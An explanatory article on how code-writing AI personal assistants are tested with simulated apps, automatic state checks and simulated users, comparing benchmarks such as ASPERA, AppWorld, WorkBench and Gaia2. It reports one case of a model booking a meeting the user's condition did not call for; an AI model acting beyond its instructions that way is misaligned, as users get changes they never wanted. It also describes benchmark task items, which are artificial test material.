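# Testing AI personal assistants that write code: simulated apps, automatic checks and simulated users

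## What is tested when an assistant writes programs

A digital assistant, such as Siri or Alexa, is software that carries out everyday requests like setting a timer, booking a meeting or sending a message. Since about 2023, researchers have also studied assistants that run on language models, which learn from large amounts of text to write text of their own, including computer code. Such an assistant can fulfil a request by writing a small program that reads and changes the person's calendar, contacts or messages. Several research groups have built tests that measure how often these programs do what the person wanted.

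Take a request to schedule lunch with the user's entire team tomorrow at noon. It is one of 250 that Coca, Gaynor and colleagues published in *ASPERA* (2025), a study of how well language models write programs for a digital assistant. A short program can fulfil it:

1. Look up who is making the request.
2. Fetch the list of people on that person's team.
3. Read today's date, move forward one day and set the time to twelve.
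4. Create a calendar event at that time, with the people from step 2 as guests.

Each step uses API functions, which are operations that the apps offer to programs (API stands for application programming interface). In the library behind this example, `find_team_of` looks up a person's team and `add_event` writes an entry into the calendar. The whole program is called the action program. Running it changes the state, which is everything in the apps' databases and settings at a given moment. Here, it adds a lunch to tomorrow's calendar at noon, which was free.

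A faulty program could delete a week of meetings, so researchers run the assistant's programs in a simulated environment, a set of software copies of the apps and their databases. No real calendar is at risk, and every model starts from the same state.

Asper-Bench, a set of 250 tasks by Coca and colleagues, gives the model one attempt to write a program for each task. Most other tests run the model as an agent, which means that it takes an action, receives the result and chooses the next action, repeating this until it stops. A code agent acts by writing and running code, usually in several steps. A function-calling agent calls API functions directly, without writing code.

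### Why one fixed command is not enough

Older assistants match each kind of request to one command. For a five-minute timer, the assistant makes a single call and fills in the number and the unit. This works well for simple actions, but Coca and colleagues point out that covering every possible action this way would require an unmanageable number of commands. A developer could easily add a command for team lunches, but scheduling lunch with a different team member each day next week takes a loop, and canceling tomorrow's second meeting with Alice only if she has declined takes a condition.

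Dates add another difficulty. One request is for a meeting with the user's manager on the last Friday of every month until the end of the year, skipping the manager's holidays. The program has to find those Fridays and check each one against a holiday schedule. Coca and colleagues measure this sort of difficulty by cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a program. Their solutions have one path for the lunch request, eight for Alice's meeting and ten for the monthly meeting.

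A function-calling agent can also handle such requests by searching the calendar, reading the result, and then deciding whether to cancel anything. But it needs a separate call for each Friday, and the model has to keep track of its progress, which a loop would do in a program. There is some evidence that writing code helps. In *AppWorld-UL*, Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) ran the same models as code agents and as function-calling agents on 516 tasks in simulated copies of apps such as Amazon and Spotify. With Claude Opus 4.7, the code agent succeeded on 48.6% of tasks and the function-calling agent on 27.3%. With GPT-5.5, the figures were 41.8% and 24.2%.

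Writing code does not always help. On the hardest group of tasks, DeepSeek v4 Pro did about equally well either way (17.6% with code, 18.6% with function calls). The comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from loops and conditions in particular, because the tasks also test the agent's questions to the user.

### From comparing text to running programs

The obvious way to grade a program is to compare it with one an expert wrote. Andreas, Bufe and colleagues (2020) did this in *Task-Oriented Dialogue as Dataflow Synthesis* with SMCalFlow, a dataset of 41,517 English dialogues about calendars, weather, places and people. Crowdworkers played the users, and for each message an annotator supplied the program the assistant should run.

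The programs use a specialised language that the team designed for conversation. If a user has just learned the date of a retreat and asks what day of the week that is, the program is `dayOfWeek(refer())`, where `refer()` fetches what the user is referring to. The team trained a neural network to predict these programs and counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the annotator's program exactly. The network scored 66.5% on the test set.

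Many programs can fulfil the same request, so an exact comparison can mark an acceptable program as wrong. The lunch program can look up the team before or after it works out the date, and it can name the event "Lunch" or "Team lunch", without making any difference that matters to the user. Andreas and colleagues checked 100 of their network's supposed errors by hand and found 15 acceptable programs among them. Eight did the same thing by another route, and seven followed a different but reasonable reading of the request. If that share held across the whole test set, about five of the 33.5 points that the network lost would be for acceptable programs. Experts don't always agree on one program either. Two further annotators reviewed every test dialogue and left only 75% of the turns unchanged.

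A later dataset shows that longer programs make the problem far worse. *Natural Language Decomposition and Interpretation of Complex Utterances* (Jhamtani, Fang and colleagues, 2023) presents DeCU, a set of 210 complicated calendar and email requests. Domain experts wrote some of them and the language model GPT-3 generated about 60%, so they are little evidence of how often real users ask for such things. Among the requests with an expert solution, 55% need a loop and 36% need a condition. The average solution is about three times as long as one for a simple request.

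On DeCU the best method matched the expert's program exactly only 5% of the time. Jhamtani and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4 read each program and rate whether it would do what the user wanted. By that measure the same method was right 41% of the time. (The two figures cover somewhat different requests, because exact matching needs an expert solution and only 126 requests have one. That can hardly explain a gap this wide.)

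Human raters who knew the library arrived at the same 41% as GPT-4, and their scores for two rival methods were within a point of GPT-4's. This suggests that GPT-4 is a reliable judge, but part of the agreement is automatic. About 54% of the programs broke the rules of the language or used functions that did not exist, and the scoring counted all of those as wrong before either GPT-4 or the raters judged them. More importantly, nobody ran the programs. There was no real calendar, so both GPT-4 and the raters had to infer from the text what each program would do.

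The alternative is execution-based evaluation, which means running the program and inspecting the result. *DFEE* (2022) had already proposed an "execution accuracy" score for SMCalFlow. Jhamtani and colleagues still called execution-based evaluation an open research question for requests like theirs, because many of the requests make sense only with a populated database and the outcome varies with what the database contains.

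If tomorrow's calendar contains no meeting with Alice, a correct program and a blank one both change nothing, so both pass the test. The calendar needs at least two meetings with Alice, and she must have declined the second. Ideally, another version of the calendar shows that she accepted it, so that a program that cancels the meeting regardless will fail. Coca and colleagues prepare separate starting data for each branch of their conditional requests. For the lunch request, the simulated company needs people outside the user's team, because otherwise a program that invites the whole company will pass.

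Models do fall into traps of this kind. *WorkBench* (Styles, Miller and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simulated office in which one request is to book a meeting with a colleague named Dmitri if he has overdue tasks. Two of his unfinished tasks are due that day, but none is overdue, so the right response is to do nothing. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) reports that a recent model booked the meeting anyway. Someone who read only the text of its actions would have had no reason to object.

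### The parts of a test

Every test that runs the program needs the same few parts. Chen and colleagues write a task as T = (I, S₀, E, K), where I is the instruction, S₀ is the starting state, E is the check and K is the user's knowledge. K covers the facts that only the user has and that the assistant must ask for. If K is empty, the instruction and the apps contain everything the assistant needs, and no user has to take part.

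For the lunch request, I is the sentence about lunch. A setup program creates S₀ by filling the databases with a user, a team and some colleagues outside it. After the run, a check program inspects the new state and returns pass or fail. It must look for the lunch and for side effects, meaning changes the user did not ask for, such as a second event or a deleted meeting. If the request only seeks information, the check compares the answer from the assistant's program with the correct one. Some tests use other checks, such as a language model that grades screenshots against a list of criteria.

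Most tasks also come with a solution from the test's developers, which proves that the task is possible. Nobody compares the model's program with it line by line. The solution is the smallest part of the work of making a task. For their 250 tasks, Coca and colleagues have about 9,000 lines of solutions, 13,000 lines of setup programs and 17,500 lines of check programs.

K matters when the request leaves something out. Chen and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to return the shirt they bought last week, when the order history shows several shirts. Neither the instruction nor the state shows which one the user means. K holds the answer as a question paired with a reply, and a simulated user gives it to the assistant. The simulated user is a language model or a script that plays the person who made the request. In AppWorld-UL, the assistant messages this user through an API function,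 and a language model writes the reply from K. Asper-Bench has no simulated user. A program there may stop and signal that it needs the user's input, but no reply comes.

The simulated user converses with the assistant, while other simulated people, such as Alice and Dmitri, exist only as database entries or scheduled messages. In one AppWorld-UL task, the user's brother has sent money for some shopping, but the amount does not match the price of the items he asked for. The brother is represented only by the payment and the list. When the assistant points out the mismatch, the simulated user replies that the brother forgot to mention an item.

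A test can also represent the user as data, without anyone playing the part. *MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) fills a simulated computer with the life of Michael Scott, the manager from the television series *The Office*, including 2,398 emails and 1,812 bank transactions. The assistant can read all of it but cannot ask Michael anything. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) falls between simulating a user and representing one only as stored data. In one example, the user wants the family's streaming password from their mother, and later asks the assistant to pass it on to their father when it arrives. The scenario's writers prepared both the user's second message and the mother's email in advance.

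### The main benchmarks

Researchers call a fixed set of such tasks a benchmark. The table lists the ones that matter most for personal assistants. Some don't have the model write code, but all of them let a model act in a simulated environment and then grade what it did. Trivedi and colleagues created AppWorld, and Chen and colleagues later added a simulated user to it. ToolSandbox, by Lu and colleagues, had a simulated user from the start. *ARE* (2025) introduced Gaia2 and describes the platform it runs on.

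Unlike the others, tau-bench, by Yao and colleagues, concerns customer service. The assistant works for a shop or an airline and must follow the company's rules, while the simulated user plays a customer. Tau-bench is in the table because most of the evidence on how simulated users behave, and how they differ from real people, comes from it and its successors.

| Benchmark | Authors | Year | Tasks | How the model acts | Simulated user |
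|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkBench | Styles and colleagues | 2024 | 690 | Function calls | No |
| AppWorld | Trivedi and colleagues | 2024 | 750 | Code or function calls | No |
| ToolSandbox | Lu and colleagues | 2024 | 1,032 | Function calls | Yes |
| tau-bench | Yao and colleagues | 2024 | 165 | Function calls | Yes, as a customer |
| ASPERA (Asper-Bench) | Coca and colleagues | 2025 | 250 | One program | No |
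| Gaia2 | Froger and colleagues | 2025 | 800, plus 320 variants | Function calls | Prepared messages only |
| MyPCBench | Jang and colleagues | 2026 | 184 | Mouse, keyboard and typed commands | No |
| AppWorld-UL | Chen and colleagues | 2026 | 516 | Code or function calls | Yes |

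## Building the simulated apps, data and people

A test can only include requests that its simulated environment supports. If the apps can't book a meeting room, no task can require it, and if the user has no old emails, no task can depend on finding one. Developers must decide how many apps to copy, how the apps affect each other, whose data to put in them and whether anything in them changes while the assistant works. More apps and data make the environment more like a real phone, but they also leave more room for bugs, which can look like mistakes by the assistant.

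### From one office to a whole computer

The lunch request comes from a small environment in which Coca and colleagues simulate a single company. Its employees belong to teams, report to managers and book meeting rooms. The environment has seven databases and a library of 49 functions and 20 classes (a class defines a type of object, such as an employee or a calendar event). Twenty-two of the functions are in a module for dates and times, which the team deliberately made large to test reasoning about time.

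The documentation is about 2,400 words long, so a model can read all of it before writing a program. The team also tested a harder setup, in which the model goes through the library one module at a time and picks the functions it expects to need. OpenAI's o1 succeeded on 72.8% of tasks with the full documentation and on 28.4% when it had to pick functions, selecting only about two thirds of those it needed. A real phone offers far more functions than this library, so an assistant there would also have to search. However, it could go back for a function it had missed, whereas Asper-Bench allows only one attempt.

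AppWorld has about ten times as many functions, roughly 475 across nine apps. Its setup programs copy a shared base database and alter the copy for each task. This kind of environment takes a lot of work to build, but other researchers can reuse it. Chen and colleagues made their tasks by altering existing ones, and could use behaviour the apps already had. In one task, the user wants to forward an email to an address that doesn't exist. The email app returns an error, which gives the assistant a reason to ask for the right address.

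A small environment can be difficult in other ways. Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *TOOLSANDBOX*, built only 34 functions, covering contacts, messages, reminders, maps and similar matters, but made many of them depend on the phone's settings. Suppose the user asks the assistant to text a friend:

1. The assistant calls `send_message`, which fails with a connection error because cellular service is off.
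2. It tries to turn cellular service on, which fails because the phone is in low battery mode.
3. It turns low battery mode off, turns cellular service on and sends the message.

The user has mentioned none of these settings. The assistant has to work out from the errors what is wrong and then return to the original request. About 44% of the functions read, need or change the phone's state in some way. Turning off low battery mode would normally count as a side effect, but here the task is impossible without it. (Whether a person with 5% battery left would want this is another matter.)

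Lu and colleagues kept the number of functions low so that experts could mark the key events of each task by hand. Where a local version was impractical, as with stock prices, some functions call live web services, whose results can change between runs.

MyPCBench simulates a whole Linux computer, with an office suite and 17 web apps that imitate services such as Gmail, Uber and Chase. Jang and colleagues had a coding agent, Claude Code, write the apps. The apps hold about 42,000 records in 226 database tables, all belonging to one fictional user, Michael Scott.

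The records in different apps agree because a program generates them from shared events. For example, one entry in the persona file describes a dinner with Holly at Cooper's Seafood House. The program turns this entry into a restaurant reservation, a bank charge, a calendar entry, a message asking Jim what to wear, and a browser search for how to be charming at dinner. Some apps also stay linked during the test, so a new food order produces a bank charge and a confirmation email.

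A request to check whether Michael can afford both of his planned trips makes sense only if the travel and bank records match. The team also planted some contradictions to test whether an assistant reads all the relevant sources or stops at the first.

This depth limits variety, because every task concerns the same man. In ASPERA, a setup program can create a different user and company for each task, but it creates little beyond what the task needs, so an assistant searching the calendar has few irrelevant meetings to sort through. The table compares these designs and Gaia2, which falls in between.

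| Environment | What it simulates | What the assistant can use | Starting data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPERA | One company's calendar, staff directory and rooms | 49 functions | Created for each task |
| AppWorld | Nine everyday apps | About 475 functions | A shared database, altered for each task |
| ToolSandbox | A phone and its settings | 34 functions | Set for each task |
| Gaia2 | A phone with 12 apps | 101 functions | Ten ready-made users |
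| MyPCBench | A computer with 17 web apps | Screen, keyboard and command line | One user with about 42,000 records |

Each of Gaia2's ten users comes with 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of emails, chats, contacts and other content (a token is a word or part of a word). Many models can't read that much at once, so the assistant has to search it. The language model Llama 3.3 70B generates the content by expanding a short description of each person into the contents of each app. It follows a map of which apps depend on which, so that the contacts match the people in the messages. *ARE* acknowledges that the more complicated links between apps are still missing.

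### A clock that runs while the model thinks

Froger and colleagues point out that the environments in AppWorld and ToolSandbox change only when the assistant acts. In real use, a colleague may cancel a meeting while the assistant is still looking for a room. Gaia2's platform, ARE, can simulate such changes.

In one Gaia2 task, the user wants the assistant to message everyone they are meeting today and ask who is ordering the cab. If no one responds within three minutes, the assistant should order one itself. The simulated clock keeps running while the model generates text, so a model that reasons for too long can miss the deadline. The model also has to remember the deadline, which ordinary tests don't require.

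The scenario's writers schedule events in advance, either at a fixed time or after some other event. A setting determines which events the assistant hears about. At the lowest level, it receives only the user's messages and has to check the inbox itself for replies. At the middle level, which Gaia2 uses, it is also notified of emails, chat messages and calendar events. At the highest level, it is notified of every event. The assistant can call a function to wait for some minutes or until the next notification. The simulation then skips ahead, so a scenario that covers several hours can finish in minutes. The clock stops after the assistant reports back, until the user replies.

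A running clock makes the score depend partly on the speed of the service behind the model. Froger and colleagues deal with outages by pausing the clock during each response and then moving it forward by the time that generating the text should take. This removes the effect of outages, but a model on faster hardware still has an advantage. That isn't purely a flaw, because a user waiting for a cab doesn't care why the assistant is slow. Accurate models can still be too slow. In 2025, GPT-5 with a high reasoning setting had the best overall score on Gaia2, 42%, but failed on the time-sensitive tasks.

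### Making the apps respond

When the assistant calls `add_event` in ASPERA or AppWorld, ordinary code produces the response and changes the calendar. The same call in the same state has the same result, and a check program can read the databases afterwards. However, somebody has to write and debug every function. A simulated app may also differ from the real one, although this matters less when the model gets documentation for the simulated version.

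*MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) simulates services such as Slack, Instagram and Lark (a workplace app with chat and calendars), which researchers can't easily share because every action belongs to somebody's account. The team set up test accounts and wrote valid calls for each function. A language model then altered these to produce invalid calls, for example by leaving out a required field. The team recorded how the real service responded to each call, then had a model write a Python program that behaves the same way. The program stores the user's data in a file, so a meeting that the assistant creates is still there later.

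Wang and colleagues tested the method on 50 recorded calls to Lark, half of which had succeeded. They rebuilt the data that each call had started from and ran the call on the simulated version. The simulation accepted or rejected the call as the real Lark had in 47 cases (94%). A version that relied on the documentation alone matched in 29 cases (58%) and rejected 13 of the 25 valid calls, so the recordings evidently contain rules that the documentation leaves out. The test covered only 50 calls to one app, and the 94% measures whether a call succeeds, not whether the calendar ends up in the right state.

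The easiest option is to write no code for the apps and have a language model simulate them. *OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a model the rules of the environment, a list of functions and the starting state. When the assistant calls a function, this model writes a plausible response. There is no database, so the current state exists only in the text of the conversation. The method let the team cover 100 kinds of professional work, including hospital triage and customs processing, for which no public test software exists. They could also make functions time out or return incomplete data by adding a few rules to the prompt.

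The scores turn out to depend heavily on which model plays the apps. Eight assistants averaged 67.9% with Gemini 3 Flash in that role, 63.4% with Qwen 3.5 Plus and 29.3% with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 was the best of the eight as an assistant, so skill at using apps does not guarantee skill at imitating them. Hu and colleagues compared individual runs and found GPT-5.2 changing the world it was supposed to simulate:

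- It left a database specialist out of a staff list, so the assistant handed an urgent ticket to the wrong person.
- It refused to authorise a return because the 30-day window had passed, although the task contained no such check.
- It added two empty rooms to a hospital, and the assistant moved a patient into one of them.

The hospital example is less clear than Hu and colleagues suggest, because the instruction told the assistant to use the room that another patient had just left. The comparison also favours Gemini 3 Flash, since the team built the tasks with it and kept only those that could be solved that way. With Qwen 3.5 Plus, 24 of the 28 pairs of assistants ranked in the same order as with Gemini, and the top three kept their order. Readers can therefore put some trust in the ranking when the simulator is good, but much less in the percentages.

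*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models make such errors, using 400 function calls from 167 simulated environments that run on ordinary code. For each call, a model received the complete state and the function's code, and had to predict the response and every change to the state. The researchers compared each prediction with what the code had done.

The seven models were right 99% to 100% of the time when a call changed nothing. On the 300 calls that did change something, they predicted the new state correctly only 10% to 23% of the time. Accuracy fell quickly as the number of changes grew. The models were right in 36% to 72% of cases with one change, and in at most 4% with five.

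Worse, the response often didn't reveal the error. For four of the models, when a call made at least three changes and the predicted state was wrong, the response was still exactly right in 50% to 64% of cases. For example, an assistant could receive confirmation that a meeting exists even though the stored calendar lacks its guests.

These figures probably overstate the problem in some respects. A single wrong field counts as a failure, and some fields, such as the exact time the code ran, are impossible to predict. The main results also come from models running without extended reasoning. On the other hand, the models were given the exact state and the code, while a model that plays an app in OccuBench has to keep track of the state itself.

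Liu and colleagues also trained a small model to predict the state. It was correct on 45.3% of all 400 calls, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven. Both figures are less impressive than they look, because always predicting that nothing changes would score 25%.

When testing a calendar assistant, ordinary code is the safer way to simulate the app, because the assistant's success depends on the calendar's final state. Having a model play the app makes more sense when no copy of the app exists and the test judges the steps the assistant took, as OccuBench does.

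### People who exist only as data

The simulated people in these environments are much simpler than the apps. When the assistant invites the whole team to lunch in ASPERA, it can assume that anyone whose calendar is free will accept, and nobody asks for a different time. Finding a time for five real colleagues often takes several rounds, because people have preferences that their calendars don't show.

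Gaia2 comes closer, because its people can reply. In the streaming password example, the assistant asks the user's mother in the chat app and she answers by email, so an assistant that keeps searching the chat will never find the password. In another scenario, the user is seeing a property with a friend, Kaida, and wants the calendar updated if she suggests a different property or time. These replies test whether the assistant notices new information and changes its plan.

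The platform can hold back a prewritten reply until the assistant takes an action, such as sending a message, but the mother's answer is the same whether the question was polite, confusing or far too revealing. She has no reason to ask who is writing. She also has no goals of her own, so the assistant never has to weigh her interests against the user's. A high score on such tasks is weak evidence that an assistant could settle a disagreement over dates or deal with a contact who tries to take advantage of it.

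Language models could play these people too, but that would bring back the problems of model-played apps. Runs would also be harder to compare, because a friend might agree in one run and refuse in the next. Researchers who use a language model to play the user already have this problem.

Most simulated people also have very little personal history. Jang and colleagues went further than most by giving Michael's contacts relationships, birthdays, shared activities and their own ways of writing messages. They could do this at scale because the material came from *The Office*, and coding agents could draw on their existing knowledge of the series.

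The assistant might be able to draw on the same knowledge. Models trained on text about the series have learned that Pam's surname is Beesly and that Holly matters to Michael, but they would have no such information about an ordinary user's friends. For most tasks, this knowledge can help only partly, because the series does not reveal how much Michael usually tips on food deliveries in this simulated life, or how many airline miles he has. The grading limits the benefit further, because the judge model looks for evidence in the screenshots and the record of actions.

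Jang and colleagues found assistants making up facts about Michael instead of reading them in only 31 of the 884 failures they classified. However, that count leaves out correct guesses, which would not appear among the failures. Comparing the scores with those for an invented person would be a better test. The program builds Michael's data from a single persona file, so another persona would be fairly easy to add, although the tasks would need new names and answers.

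### Attempts at richer lives

Another way to get a history is to simulate the life that produces it. *SenWorld* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates one day in the lives of 16 personas in a virtual Beijing, using real map, weather and holiday data. A language model proposes what each persona does next, and code checks whether it is possible, so a persona can't travel to a place that doesn't exist. When one persona texts another, the message appears on both phones.

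The team compared the resulting phone records with a private set from real users. The mix of contacts, texts, calls, schedules, notes and alarms was similar, with a divergence of 0.07 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Texts and calls also happened at similar times of day in both sets.

Simulated texts averaged 53 characters, compared with 114 for real ones. The 16 simulated phones held only 61 contacts in total, fewer than four each. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to real people collecting contacts over years. Only seven personas held conversations, and one married couple produced 69% of everything said.

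These personas make their own plans, but only while the data is being produced. The team then turned the final state of the phones into 717 requests to find a particular record. A commercial phone assistant found the right record in 98.9% of cases. Its eight failures all involved calls or texts, often where the request depended on a family relationship or on who had sent the message. The assistant had already passed the company's real-user tests, so the simulation exposed new failures. But the high success rate shows that a more elaborate world does not by itself make the requests hard. The data is not public, so other researchers cannot check either point.

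Test data can also come partly from real people. *Benchmarking Personal Intelligence Agents on Long-Horizon Real-User Daily Traces* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JARVIS-Bench, which is based on logs collected from 42 people over 28 to 44 days, about topics such as food, work, exercise and shopping. The benchmark has about 440 events per person. Participants wrote roughly half of them, and a language-model pipeline added the rest to fill gaps. Participants confirmed that a random sample of the additions was realistic.

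Each participant also answered 100 four-option multiple-choice questions about their preferences, and models had to predict the answers. With the full log, the best model got 55.0% right, compared with 25% for guessing. Adding a description of the person and a deliberately vague summary of their survey answers raised the best score to 73.2%. The logs helped considerably more than the descriptions of the person. This is a reason to doubt that a short persona, like those Gaia2 starts from, captures much of what an assistant would need to know.

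These scores are somewhat circular, because the pipeline used the survey answers when it planted clues in the added events. Removing the clues lowered accuracy by three to six points in the condition with the most information, so most of the performance there does not depend on them. A larger limitation here is that Zhang and colleagues test only prediction. The models guess what a person prefers, how they feel or whether they would welcome help, but never book, send or cancel anything. Testing actions with such a record would require loading it into working apps and writing requests whose correct outcome is known.

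## Writing the requests and the starting data

Once the simulated apps work, researchers need requests whose correct outcome they know in advance. For each task, somebody has to word the request, fill the databases with the data it needs and work out what should change. Research teams have done this in four main ways, and the table shows who or what supplies each part.

| Method | Benchmark | Tasks | Who writes the requests | Where the correct outcome comes from |
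|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | WorkBench | 690 from 69 templates | Researchers | A function calculates it |
| Templates | AppWorld | 750 from 250 templates | Researchers | Programmers write a solution and checks |
| Developer with a language model | Asper-Bench | 250 | GPT-4o or the developer | GPT-4o drafts programs and the developer corrects them |
| Annotators drawing graphs | Gaia2 | 800, plus 320 variants | Annotators | Annotators lay out the correct actions |
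| Requests from real users | MyPCBench | 184 | Members of an online community, with rewriting by the researchers | A coding agent drafts criteria and the researchers review them |

### Templates

A template is a request with gaps for names, dates or amounts. One template in WorkBench is a request to cancel the user's next meeting with a colleague. A program fills in a name, such as Carlos, and the template's function finds the next meeting with Carlos and removes it. A correct assistant should produce the same calendar.

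Styles and colleagues wrote 69 templates by hand, each with three wordings, and filled each template ten times. In one wording of a request to cancel all future meetings with someone, the user explains that the person is leaving the company.

Creating the first task from each template takes most of the work, and the other nine take almost none. But the ten tasks can be nearly the same problem. In two of the published examples, the user wants to remind everyone about the first event on a certain day, and only the date differs. Styles and colleagues argue that the tasks are varied enough, because GPT-4 solved all ten tasks or none in only 15 templates, and solved some but not others in the remaining 54.

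Some of this variation may come from filling the gaps automatically. In 122 of the 690 tasks, the right response is to change nothing, for instance when the user asks to cancel the meetings on a day that has none. GPT-4 passed 75% of these tasks and 36% of the rest. The open model Mixtral-8x7B passed 77% of these tasks and 2% of the rest, so an assistant that did nothing would also have passed most of the tasks that Mixtral did. These tasks help catch an assistant that acts too eagerly, but including too many of them gives a useless assistant a high score.

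AppWorld also uses templates, which its creators call scenarios, with three tasks for each. A generator program with three parts produces the tasks. For a scenario in which the user wants a shirt from the simulated Amazon, the parts work as follows:

- The setup part picks a user, a colour and a size, and prepares the database to suit.
- The evaluation part contains the checks on the final state.
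- The solution part is a program that buys the shirt.

In AppWorld, the setup part runs for each task, so the task's writers decide whether the right shirt is in stock. This takes more programming than WorkBench's approach, which starts every task from the same databases. According to *ProST* (2025), which used AppWorld to train small models, a task takes about 50 lines of code and 9.8 function calls on average. Chen and colleagues spent about six hours on each alteration for AppWorld-UL, even though the apps and the original programs already existed.

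Their results also show that GPT-5.5 often solved some of a scenario's three tasks and failed others. On the original tasks, it succeeded in 85.3% of cases and completed all three tasks in 70.6% of the 34 scenarios. This means 15 failures spread over ten scenarios, so even in those ten the model solved half of the tasks. The figures can't show whether some versions are harder than others or whether the model is inconsistent.

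### A developer working with a language model

Coca and colleagues object that templates limit the variety of actions that a test can cover. In ASPERA, a developer instead creates tasks one by one in a chat with a language model, GPT-4o. Suppose the request is to cancel the user's lunch with Jill. The work has three steps:

1. **Request and action program.** The developer gives GPT-4o the library's documentation, five example programs and some rules, such as no work meetings at weekends unless the user wants them. GPT-4o writes a request together with a program that fulfils it. The developer can also write the request and leave only the program to the model.
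2. **Setup program.** GPT-4o writes code that creates an employee named Jill and some meetings with her. It can use the assistant's own functions and extra tools, including one that builds a company with teams and managers. The prompt forbids it to create anything that the assistant is supposed to create, because the task would then be complete before the assistant starts.
3. **Check program.** GPT-4o writes code that runs the setup program, records the relevant data, runs the action program and compares the result with what should have happened.

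The developer can run the programs at any point and correct them, or tell the model what to add. For instance, the developer can list what the setup program must put in the calendar, or ask for several setup programs for one request.

At each step, GPT-4o can see what it wrote before. This helps the three programs fit together, but a misreading of the request in the first step can carry over into the other two, and only the developer is there to catch it. If GPT-4o takes "lunch" to mean any meeting with Jill, it may create only one meeting, and its check will then pass the wrong solution.

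GPT-4o probably made many of them. When Coca and colleagues later tested it on the finished tasks, with the same documentation and examples, it solved only 45%. Its drafts may have been correct more often, since it could choose requests it knew how to program. Even so, Coca and colleagues report that GPT-4o did not reliably produce suitable tasks without supervision.

In 71 of the 250 finished tasks, the user wants information, and in the rest the assistant has to change something. On average, a task has about 36 lines of solution code, 52 lines of setup code and 70 lines of checking code, so the model saves most of the typing on the starting data and the checks.

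A language model that writes many requests in a row tends to repeat itself. Coca and colleagues took three measures against this:

- They showed GPT-4o the requests it had already written and told it not merely to paraphrase them.
- They steered it with instructions, such as to write requests that involve coordinating several people's schedules.
- They discarded repetitive or poor results by hand.

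They acknowledge that models don't always follow such instructions and that filtering gets harder as the collection grows. Some similar tasks remain. Three requests are for a project update with the user's manager before 3 PM tomorrow. One adds that the user must be free, and another that both people must be. These differences are useful because an assistant that ignores the manager's calendar will fail the request that requires both to be free but may pass the others. Still, the three tasks are hardly independent.

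### Annotators who draw graphs

Neither method handles events that happen during a task very naturally. For Gaia2, Froger and colleagues had human annotators explore the simulated phone and draw each scenario as a graph of events, where an arrow from one event to another means that the first must happen before the second. Each graph starts with the user's opening message. The annotator then adds the actions that a correct assistant would take, messages from other people and any later requests from the user.

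The drawing tool immediately rejects some mistakes, such as an event with nothing leading to it or event times that contradict each other. The team estimated that it made annotation about five times faster. Other annotators then validated every scenario over several rounds, and the team used a baseline agent to adjust the difficulty. Human annotators could solve all the tasks, so impossible tasks were not the reason for models' low scores in 2025.

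The annotators wrote 800 scenarios, 160 for each of five abilities: carrying out a series of actions, searching, noticing ambiguity, adapting to changes and acting on time. Froger and colleagues made another 320 by altering a subset of 160 in two ways. One version adds random errors and irrelevant messages. The other replaces the apps with other agents, so the assistant has to, for example, ask an agent to send an email instead of sending it directly.

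The correct actions are the same in both versions, so the variants need no new annotation and take little work to make. They add no new requests, so the total of 1,120 scenarios overstates the variety of what users want, but they do measure how well an assistant copes with worse conditions.

### Requests from real users

Jang and colleagues started with 2,749 use cases from the Discord community of OpenClaw, a personal assistant that runs on language models. The use cases were anonymous paraphrases of users' requests. The team dropped near-duplicates, requests that no simulated computer could fulfil (such as calling the user's mother), and requests that needed an app outside their 17. This left 184 use cases, or about 7%.

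The researchers then changed the people, restaurants, dates and accounts to fit Michael Scott's life. A coding agent drafted the tasks and the grading criteria. At least two researchers reviewed each task and carried it out on the simulated computer. They confirmed that every person and thing in the request existed on it, that it contained the answer, that a screenshot could show whether each criterion was met, and that no other task was nearly identical.

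The resulting requests sound more like everyday speech than most benchmark tasks do. In one, Michael wants to send Pam a hundred dollars because she "covered me last weekend". In another, he wants to know what he usually tips on food deliveries so he can set a default. A researcher working from a list of API functions probably wouldn't have invented the second one.

However, real users supplied only the kinds of request. Jang and colleagues supplied the details and much of the wording, and their choice of apps limited which requests they could include. A request about a medical appointment, for example, would be left out if there were no suitable app. Members of an assistant's online community are also likely to be enthusiasts, who may delegate more complicated things than most people would. The 184 tasks are therefore better evidence that some people want such help than of how often people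 want it.

### Proving that a task is possible

When an assistant fails a task, the task itself may be at fault. The usual safeguard is a reference solution, a program that starts from the same data as the assistant and must pass the task's check. AppWorld runs the solution part of each scenario to catch such faults. Chen and colleagues do the same for their altered tasks, using stored answers in place of the simulated user. When they combined several alterations in one task, they dropped every combination whose solution failed.

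A solution that passes proves that the task can be completed in at least one way. If the shirt is out of stock, or the check requires an email that no function can send, the solution fails and the developers find out. But a passing solution doesn't prove that the request describes the outcome the check requires, because the same person or model often writes both from the same understanding. It also doesn't show whether the check accepts other correct solutions.

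WorkBench shows how much can slip through. It works out each correct outcome directly from the databases, so nobody needs to reach that outcome through the assistant's functions. When Styles and Miller returned to the benchmark in 2026, they found several kinds of fault:

- Some requests always contained the words "more than", although the function sometimes calculated the answer for "less than".
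- One request was for the person with the fewest overdue tasks, but the function left out everybody who had none.
- Some requests were for finding who had the fewest or most tasks. The assistant could not do this, because its search returned at most five results and no function listed the staff.
- Ten requests to send an email showed line breaks as code. An assistant that copied the text faithfully failed all ten.

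A reference solution that used only the assistant's functions would have exposed the impossible search. It would probably have missed the first two faults, because a solution built on the same wrong calculation would give the same wrong answer. The email fault also shows a drawback of templates, since one mistake in a template can spoil every task made from it.

Styles and Miller changed the wording or the correct outcome of 56 tasks, or 8% of the benchmark. Counting the changes that affect whether a correct attempt can pass raises the share to about 14%. GPT-4's score rose from 49% to 57% on the corrected version. This eight-point error is larger than many of the score gaps that people read as differences in ability between models.

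### Ambiguous and unnatural requests

Some requests can reasonably be read in more than one way. One task in Asper-Bench is to find out who in "our team" has not yet booked any vacation. OpenAI's o1 included the user in its list, and Coca and colleagues count this as an error because the user was asking about the others. Most people would probably agree, but the user is also a member of the team. A check program can accept several outcomes if whoever writes it notices the different readings. Coca and colleagues do this for "next Friday", which can mean the coming Friday or the one after.

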